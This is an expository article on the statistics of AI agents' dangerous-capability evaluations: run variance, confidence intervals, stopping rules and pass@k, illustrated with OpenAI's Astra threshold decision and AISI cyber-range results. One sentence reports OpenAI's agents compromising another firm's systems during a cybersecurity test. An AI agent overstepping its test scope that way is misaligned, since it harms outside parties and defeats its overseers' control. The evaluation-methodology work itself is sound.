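# How to make statistically sound claims about what AI agents can and cannot do

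## What it means to say that an agent can or cannot do a task

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and work through many steps towards a goal. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an agent could cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. Evaluators give the agent tasks that stand in for the harmful act, usually in an isolated environment, and record whether it succeeds. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it and what safeguards it needs.

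Agents behave randomly, so the same agent with the same settings may succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. Saying that an agent "can" do a task is therefore a claim about probability, but it leaves out how often the agent succeeds, how many attempts it gets and what each attempt costs.

### The Critical threshold and the case of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how one developer makes these decisions. It covers three areas of danger, including cybersecurity, and defines two levels of capability in each, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level needs such safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity,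 a model reaches Critical if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

The assessment starts with automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a warning sign. A group of company leaders then reviews the results and may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that experts should investigate further. The definition they apply uses the word "can" without specifying a success rate, number of attempts or price. If a model built the kind of exploit it describes once in two hundred attempts, two careful readers of the definition could disagree about whether that model is Critical.

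The question became practical on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. The announcement cited strong preliminary results and expert assessments, but gave no success rates or numbers of runs. OpenAI nevertheless immediately isolated test environments, restricted network access, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

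After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on September 1 that the model met the threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI released the model two days later, and it was the company's first at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

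"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence without claiming that the agent can or cannot do the task. An evaluator may say it because the agent did alarmingly well or because they tested too little to exclude anything. OpenAI gave strong performance as its reason, but without the number of runs, readers cannot check how much of the doubt more testing would have removed.

### Why identical runs differ

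A run is one complete try by an agent at one task, from a fresh start to success or cutoff. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a run as a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the goal, the conversation so far and earlier tool results. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and a random number generator usually picks one. This repeats until the model has produced a piece of text, which the surrounding software parses into an action, such as a search or a command. The tool's result is added to the context, and the loop starts again. One different token can therefore change the command, the result it returns, and the probabilities of everything the model writes afterwards.

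An evaluator could in principle replay a run exactly by fixing the model, the context, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment, but evaluators rarely control all of these. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a web page unchanged, prevent a timeout, or make a commercial model service process a request under the same hidden conditions twice.

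Those hidden conditions matter even when the model doesn't choose tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the model samples. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. That order changes with the type of chip and with the number of users' requests that a server processes together in a batch. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, the resulting small difference can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured these effects across types of graphics processor, numbers of processors and batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% across 12 such set-ups with the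 most probable token always chosen, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

The environment also makes results vary by chance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a set-up that killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded its memory allowance, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Infrastructure errors of all kinds affected 5.8% of tasks, but most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway, so the effect on the score was smaller than that figure suggests. Agents that browse the web encounter slow pages and server errors. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs of the same web tasks can have nearly equal total scores but different outcomes on a good share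 of the individual tasks.

Controlling the test environment clearly reduces variation between runs. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks involve expiring data and limits on the rate of requests, replaced the real clock with a simulated one, seeded every random element and set the temperature to 0. Most results were then identical in all three runs. Eight tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation, chiefly those where the agent had to make decisions under time pressure, and the other 25 looked essentially deterministic. Three runs are few, though. An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has an 86% chance of failing all three, which would make its results look deterministic too.

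### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

The largest of these measurements is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real GitHub reports, where automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. They tested three models, which were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Each combination ran at the temperature its developers recommend and again at temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. Running each one ten times on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 recorded runs with 1.88 million tool calls.

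Most published scores come from a single pass through the benchmark. Here each configuration had ten passes, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 21.4% of the tasks on its worst pass and 26.4% on its best, so someone who saw only one pass could have honestly reported either figure.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores less variable. The standard deviation of the ten scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average, rose in four of the six pairs of model and scaffold and fell in none. A standard deviation from ten values can easily be off by a quarter, so this is only weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation, but it is good evidence that temperature 0 does not make an agent deterministic.

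Bjarnason and colleagues also looked at where two runs on the same task first differ. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, given the same request to change a component of the web framework Django, produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

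A case like this shows how a trivial difference can decide the outcome, but not how often it does, since many runs diverge early and still reach the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect, which is plausible, but they did not test it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports design problems in SWE-bench Verified. Flawed tasks distort what a score means, but they do not by themselves make one agent's score vary between repeated runs.

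The models in the study were open ones that solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, but stronger agents' results also vary from run to run, at least on individual tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five newer agents five times each on 50 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 27% to 42% of tasks changed result across five runs, in a group of agents that included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In a separate set of repeated runs on 87 tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once and only 12 of those every time.

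*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, reports more reassuring results. Three complete repeats with two models produced standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, and the ranking of the models never changed. Both figures fall within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Totals over many tasks are fairly steady because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. A dangerous-capability evaluation may depend on a few tasks, or only one, so it can't rely on this cancelling.

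### The success rate and the independent-runs model

The quantity behind all these numbers is the success rate, written p: the true, unknown probability that one run of a given agent on a given task succeeds. An evaluator who carries out n runs and counts c successes has the observed rate c/n, which only estimates p. The simplest useful model treats each run as an independent draw, like the toss of a biased coin that lands on success with probability p. The probability of exactly c successes in n runs is then

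C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the n runs succeed. Two special cases do much of the work in this subject. All n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing every one of ten runs, so an evaluator who stops there will probably report that the agent cannot do the task. Someone who runs the same agent a hundred times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. The two may therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both calculate correctly.

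An estimate of p needs a statement of its uncertainty, usually a confidence interval. This is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. For three successes in ten runs, a standard method gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%.

The symbol p has no meaning until the evaluator specifies the agent. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, settings and tools, and changing any of these makes a different agent. In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature solved 63.5% of the tasks in the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0, so an evaluator who lowers the temperature to make results repeatable may measure a weaker agent. The success rate also depends on the run budget, which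 is the limit on tokens, steps, time or money within a single run, so the rate at a budget of ten dollars is weak evidence of the rate at a thousand.

Independence between runs is an assumption, and evaluators can violate it without noticing. If an agent keeps notes from one run to the next, its later runs depend on its earlier ones. Runs on the same afternoon share the same server load, and Anthropic observed informally, without measuring the effect, that pass rates vary with the time of day. A hundred runs in one bad hour can therefore be less informative than twenty spread over a week. Repeated runs by Sediqin and colleagues suggest a similar problem. In one campaign with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% of 87 tasks changed result between runs. In a second campaign with the same configuration, on a stratified random sample of 50 of those tasks, 46% did. Sediqin and colleagues estimated that the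 choice of tasks alone would have produced about 13 unstable tasks in the second campaign, but they saw 23.

Researchers in fuzzing and stochastic optimization had to evaluate programs that behave randomly long before language models could use tools. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding another program large numbers of randomly generated inputs, and it may find a given bug in the first hour or miss it all day. A stochastic optimizer makes random choices as it searches for the best solution to a problem, so its result and running time differ from one run to the next. Because repeating a run often takes little more than a new random seed and some machine time, researchers could see early on that they could learn little from one run. They had to work out how to count failed runs, set time limits and compare two programs that each succeed only sometimes. Evaluators of agents now face the same questions,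 but their runs cost far more.

### Four claims behind two words

Given a success rate, "the agent can do it" and "the agent cannot do it" can express four claims that need different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that the agent has succeeded at least once. It needs one successful run and a careful check that the agent did the task and did not find a leaked answer or exploit a flaw in the grading. OpenAI's account of Astra's browser attack is evidence of this kind, and no number of failures elsewhere could refute it. However, a single success reveals very little about how often the agent succeeds. One success in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 2.5%. If the number of runs isn't published, the success could be one in one or one in five hundred.

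A claim that an agent succeeds at rate p needs the number of successes, the number of runs and an uncertainty interval for p. The evaluator also needs to decide beforehand when to stop running the agent, because stopping at the first success tends to overstate the rate.

A third claim is that the agent succeeds at least once within k runs, or within a stated budget. The probability of at least one success in k runs is called pass@k. To support either version of the claim, the evaluator needs the success rate and some reason to believe that repeated runs behave like independent draws. The budget version also requires the cost of the runs, including the failed ones.

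In its strong form, "cannot" means that the agent does not succeed at any rate that matters. No finite number of failed runs proves a success rate of exactly zero, so the evaluator first has to say which rate would matter, then collect enough failures to make a rate that high implausible. Even then, the result covers only the agent under test. A better prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget may get more out of the same model, so OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Drawing out the model's abilities and measuring the success rate need separate work, since a thousand failed runs with a poor scaffold give a precise estimate of that agent's success rate but don't show what the model could do with a better scaffold.

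Much confusion arises when people use evidence for one of these claims to assert another. For example, the true report "it failed in all ten of our tests" becomes "it cannot do this" in a summary, and "it did this once" becomes "it does this".

### What a wrong answer costs

The Astra episode illustrates how disruptive it can be to conclude that an agent can, or even might, do a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effects eleven days after the first announcement. Work with Astra had to meet the strictest security rules, and many workloads stood idle until staff could move them to safer environments. Monitoring required roughly 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored work used. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its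 largest planned training run was still on hold. Not all of this disruption was due to the evaluation result, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had compromised the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

A false "can" also harms users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced security functions. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so a false "can" leaves some flaws open for longer and reduces safety as well as revenue.

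If a developer wrongly concludes that a model cannot do a dangerous task, it may release the model with safeguards made for a weaker one. This could lead to the severe harm that the threshold exists to prevent, which is hard to reverse. OpenAI reserves its closest scrutiny for harms that are felt at once or have no feasible remedy. If the developer wrongly concludes that the model can do the task, further testing can correct the error, and the developer can lift the restrictions. This difference is a good reason to act on "cannot rule out", as OpenAI did, but not to stop testing, because the burdens of the restrictions continue until the doubt is resolved.

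### Who gets to try again

Which of the four claims matters depends on how many tries an attacker has. If an intruder wants to enter one particular network that is closely watched, the first failed attempt raises an alarm and the defenders close the gap, so there is no second attempt. An agent with a 2% success rate gives this intruder a 2% chance of getting in, so the relevant figure is p itself.

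Someone who sends the same attack to a thousand companies may need only a few successes. Someone who builds an exploit in private, on their own copy of the target's software, can run the agent a thousand times, discard the failures unseen, and attack with only the exploit that works. If the agent's success rate is one in a thousand, a thousand independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. An evaluation of ten or even a hundred runs would very probably record only failures.

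The two routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold call for different measures of success and different numbers of test runs. Exploit development mostly happens in private, where a failed attempt uses up only time and computing power, so what matters is whether the agent succeeds at least once in many runs. A complete attack on a hardened live target exposes the attacker at each step, so the success rate of a single run is closer to what matters.

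Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can test whether an exploit works on their own computer within seconds. A novice with a hundred different protocols for growing a pathogen has no such quick check, so a model that gets one of them right may be of little help.

Developers can also limit k, the number of tries. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes monitoring that stops malicious users before they reach an unacceptable scale of harm, which caps k. The cap holds only while the model runs on the developer's servers. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, anyone with enough hardware can try as often as they like.

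Real attackers also depart from the coin-toss model, in ways that can raise or lower their chance of success. They learn from failures and adjust the prompt or the tools, so the hundredth try may have a better chance than the first. But a thousand companies with the same well-patched software do not give them a thousand independent chances, because whatever stops the agent at one company will probably stop it at the rest.

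## Estimating the success rate on a single task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after release, has run many agents on one hard task and published how often they succeeded. The task, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI usually gives each model ten runs, so its counts illustrate how much an evaluator can learn about the success rate p from a few expensive runs.

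### The Last Ones and its run counts

The range imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate segments, called subnets. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the agent learned whether it had completed the task but received no signal of partial progress.

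A success on this range is weaker evidence of an agent's ability than a successful attack on a well-run company. The designers planted a route for the agent to find. AISI notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the network also has no active defenders and that the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. AISI now put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10.

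AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never finished it because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that come before the industrial equipment. Its failures were therefore weak evidence about how well it could attack that equipment. The newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

Newer models have beaten these results. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that four released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it in 1 of 10. On December 1 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results for a harder range with stronger security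 and no planted route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Before calculating anything from these counts, an evaluator has to decide which runs belong together. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that the two Mythos Preview counts come from different checkpoints. These are different agents, so adding the counts to get 9 of 20 would not estimate the success rate of either one. GPT-5.5 is a harder case, because AISI reported the new count without explaining the change. If the new count came from ten fresh runs with the same settings, the best summary is the combined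 count, 5 of 20. If it included some of the original runs, adding the two counts would use those runs twice. The change itself is unsurprising, because an agent with a 25% success rate would produce different counts in two batches of ten runs about four times out of five.

### Intervals for three successes in ten

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint has an observed success rate of 30%. Several statistical methods calculate how far the true rate could plausibly be from 30%, and with only ten runs they can give noticeably different answers.

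The usual textbook method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, the method substitutes the observed rate, which here gives √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 0.145. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% interval is 30% plus or minus 28 points, or about 2% to 58%.

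The lower end is hard to believe, because an agent with a 2% success rate would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding three or more times in ten runs. The method includes 2% anyway because it uses the standard error at 30%, where results vary much more.

The Wilson interval corrects this by giving each candidate value of p its own standard error. It keeps every p for which

|c/n − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

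At p = 0.02 the standard error is only 0.044. The observed rate is then more than six standard errors away, so 2% drops out. Solving the inequality for p gives the two limits

[c + z²/2 ± z · √(c(n − c)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 3 of 10 they are about 11% and 60%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. For an agent that succeeds in three of ten runs, the lower limit is the success rate at which the chance of three or more successes would be 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%. The interval is about 7% to 65%. If the runs are independent and have the same success rate, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The interval is wider than Wilson's because the number of successes must be a whole number, so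 guaranteeing at least 95% coverage for every possible rate usually means covering more than 95%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about p before seeing any runs. A uniform prior treats all success rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, it becomes the distribution Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 33% and a middle 95% from about 11% to 61%. The evaluator can then say that p lies in this range with 95% probability, given the prior. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% is the share of intervals that would contain p if the experiment were repeated many times.

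With ten runs, the prior affects the interval considerably. If an evaluator had expected a success rate of about 10% and given that expectation the weight of ten runs, the prior would be Beta(1, 9), and the same three successes would produce an interval from about 6% to 40%. Readers can't interpret a Bayesian interval without knowing the prior.

All four methods, applied to some of the counts above and to a perfect score in ten runs, give these 95% intervals:

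| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

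For Kimi K3's single success, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative success rates. When all ten runs succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. An agent with a 69% success rate still has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in all ten runs, which is why the exact interval's lower limit is 69%. When every run fails, the normal approximation gives an interval that contains only 0%.

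GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all twelve of its runs, which supports the claim that it succeeds at least 74% of the time. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that model's lower limit depends on how the evaluator treats the run. Leaving it out gives 11 of 11 and a lower limit of 72%, while counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12 and a lower limit of 62%. Leaving it out is right if the fault was as likely to hit a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed. That may not hold, because longer runs are more exposed to faults, and GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours. If the slow runs are also the ones in which the agent struggles, dropping interrupted runs makes the agent look better than it is.

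These intervals don't account for mistakes in the set-up. Thesis9 describes a misconfiguration that started the models with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the 74% applies to the range as misconfigured.

### How often the intervals fail

Many published evaluations still use the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on small samples in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They used simulations, where the true rate is known, so they could count how often an interval contained it. They found that methods based on the CLT usually make the error bars dramatically too small, and that the bootstrap also performs poorly. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much they vary. After ten successes in ten runs, every new sample also consists of ten successes, so this interval has zero width too.

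Direct calculation confirms the problem for ten runs of a single agent. If the true success rate is 10%, the normal-approximation interval covers it in only 65% of experiments, mainly because the agent fails all ten runs 35% of the time and the interval then contains only zero. Wilson's interval covers the true rate in 93% of experiments, and the Clopper–Pearson interval covers it in 99%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods suited to small samples for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples. When successes are rare, even a few hundred runs are too few for the approximation. With 300 runs and a true success rate of 1%, a 95% interval based on it contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, because the expected number of successes is just three. Success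 rates on tests of dangerous capabilities may well be this low, so the number of successes and failures is a better guide to whether the approximation is reliable than the number of runs.

Part of their criticism is that questions in a benchmark often resemble one another, which violates the assumption of independent samples. An evaluator who repeats one task avoids that problem, but the runs can still depend on one another. Changing from the normal approximation to Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals doesn't fix this, since all three methods assume independent runs.

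For a safety claim about one task, Clopper–Pearson is the better default. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every success rate, which justifies the slightly wider interval when the result may influence a release decision. Wilson's interval suits general reporting, where coverage close to 95% on average is good enough. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, both methods lead to the same practical conclusion that the agent can attack this network, but its success rate could be one in nine or more than one half.

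### How many runs a chosen precision needs

An evaluator can work out the necessary number of runs in advance. To estimate p to within plus or minus h with 95% confidence, they need roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h².

The formula uses the normal approximation, which is acceptable for planning when it gives a large enough number of runs and the expected counts of successes and failures are not small. The required number of runs is largest at p = 0.5, so this is the safe assumption when the rate is unknown. At p = 0.5, ten runs give a margin of 31 points, and a margin of 10 points needs about 97 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so a margin of 5 points needs about 385. Clopper–Pearson intervals need a few more runs.

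When successes are rare, a margin of error in percentage points can be misleading. For example, a margin of plus or minus 5 points is too wide to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 3%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,520 runs.

The cost of repeated runs depends on the agent. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At that price, ten runs would cost $850, 97 would cost about $8,200 and 385 would cost about $33,000. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 a run, 385 runs would cost less than $500. These sums are small compared with the cost of pausing a developer's research for weeks. Time and infrastructure may be harder to find, since hundreds of runs that each last a day or more require many copies of the range running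 in parallel.

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. If a developer has decided that any success rate above 5% calls for stronger safeguards, 3 successes in 10 runs are enough, because the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 7%. If the threshold is 50%, the same ten runs don't show whether the success rate is above or below it. Choosing the threshold before testing can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed.

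Only whole runs count as independent trials, because an agent that gets stuck at step 12 never gets to try the later steps. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten runs. Treating every step as a separate trial would give 320 trials and a step success rate of 69%, with an unjustified margin of only 5 points. The average number of steps is still useful for showing progress in agents that never finish, but its uncertainty has to be calculated from the variation between whole runs.

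AISI plots this average with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Readers could easily mistake the band for a confidence interval, but a confidence interval tends to narrow with more runs, while the band can only widen or stay the same.

### When to stop

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand. But it is natural to stop at the first success, particularly when runs are expensive and the question is whether the agent can do the task at all. Stopping then is fine for answering that question, but it makes c/n a biased estimate of the success rate.

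Suppose many teams test an agent whose success rate is 10%, and each stops at its first success. One team in ten succeeds on the first run and reports 100%. Another 9% succeed on the second run and report 50%. The average reported rate is −p · ln(p)/(1 − p), where p is the true success rate, which comes to about 26%. If teams stop after at most ten runs, the average is still about 24%. These averages are too high because teams stop right after a success, when their observed rate has just risen.

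The simplest remedy is to choose n in advance and complete all the runs, even if the first one succeeds. The evaluator must also avoid adding runs in response to a disappointing or surprising result. If they want more data, they can fix the size of a second batch in advance, report both batches and analyse the whole as a two-stage experiment.

An evaluator who doesn't know even roughly how rare successes are can instead keep running the agent until it has succeeded a chosen number of times, r. If this takes n runs and r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. For example, if r is 3 and the third success comes on the tenth run, the estimate is 2/9, or about 22%, whereas c/n would give 30%. The relative precision is similar whether successes are common or rare. However, an agent that never succeeds would have to be run forever, so in practice the evaluator needs to cap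 the number of runs and take the cap into account in the estimate.

The stopping rule also affects the confidence interval. If an agent fails nine runs and succeeds on the tenth, the exact interval for its success rate is 0.3% to 45% when the evaluator planned ten runs, but 0.3% to 34% when the evaluator planned to stop at the first success.

Many Bayesians find this unreasonable. The probability of those ten outcomes depends on p in the same way under both plans, so a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same interval under either. Frequentists reply that an evaluator who chooses when to stop can steer the result, and that a reader who doesn't share the prior needs protection against this. The reply is persuasive for safety claims, because developers often test their own models and have a stake in the result.

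Intervals that are valid at any stopping time provide such protection without a fixed plan. An ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after every run, will sooner or later exclude the true rate if the evaluator continues long enough. One way to prevent this is to imagine, for each candidate value of p, a gambler who bets against it at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. The chance that the gambler ever multiplies their stake by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. So the evaluator can discard any candidate against which the gambler has done that well, and may check after every run. If the gambler spreads the bets evenly over all possible success rates, the rule is to keep every p for which

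C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c) > 1 / (20(n + 1)).

For 3 of 10 this gives about 4% to 73%, compared with 7% to 65% for Clopper–Pearson. For 10 of 10 the lower limit falls from 69% to 58%. The interval is wider, but it remains valid even if the evaluator stops at the first success, after a week of poor results or when the money runs out.

This freedom is useful when access to a model is short. Constantin reports that AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, and that the median solve took 15.4 hours. With so little time, an evaluator may not know how many runs will fit. A deadline set by the calendar doesn't bias the count by itself, but runs still in progress at the deadline are slower than average. If an agent tends to succeed quickly and fail slowly, counting only the finished runs inflates its success rate, and no confidence interval computed from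 those runs corrects that. The evaluator should start only as many runs as can reach their full budget, or report the unfinished ones separately.

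## Calculating and reading pass@k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An evaluator doesn't know p and has only a count of c successes in n runs. The obvious ways to estimate pass@k from c and n are either biased or very noisy.

### From c successes to an estimate

The most direct way to estimate pass@k is to run the agent exactly k times and record whether any run succeeded. For a single task, the estimate is then either 0% or 100%. It is right on average but varies widely. For an agent with a 30% success rate, the true pass@5 is 83%, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k), where p is the agent's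 success rate on a single run.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced this noise by making more than k runs. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. They made 200 attempts at each problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100 with the formula

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, there are 252 possible choices, of which 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Drawing five runs one at a time without replacement gives the same result, because the chance that all five are failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 8.3%. Software should use this product, because the binomial coefficients become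 enormous when n is in the hundreds.

The formula is unbiased as long as the runs are independent, have the same p, and number at least k. Any k of the n runs, chosen before looking at the results, all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such groups in which every run failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap.

Chen and colleagues show that a common shortcut, putting the observed success rate straight into the definition to get 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average. For 3 successes in 10 runs, it gives a pass@5 of 83%. The shortcut amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same failed run can count several times. Because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x, random error in c/n raises its average and so lowers the average estimate. For an agent with a 30% success rate and ten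 runs, the shortcut gives an average of 76% when the true pass@5 is 83%. The gap shrinks as n grows, so an agent can appear to improve merely because someone ran it more times, but Chen and colleagues found that it had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. In a safety evaluation, this bias makes the agent look less dangerous than it is.

An unbiased estimator can still miss in a single experiment, because its errors cancel only on average over many repeated experiments. If the true rate is 30%, the shortcut's 83% is exactly right in this example and the unbiased formula's 92% is too high. But ten runs of this agent will sometimes produce only one success or none, for which the unbiased formula gives 50% and 0%, and those low values balance the high ones. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 21 points with ten runs, compared with 37 for an evaluator who stops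 at five.

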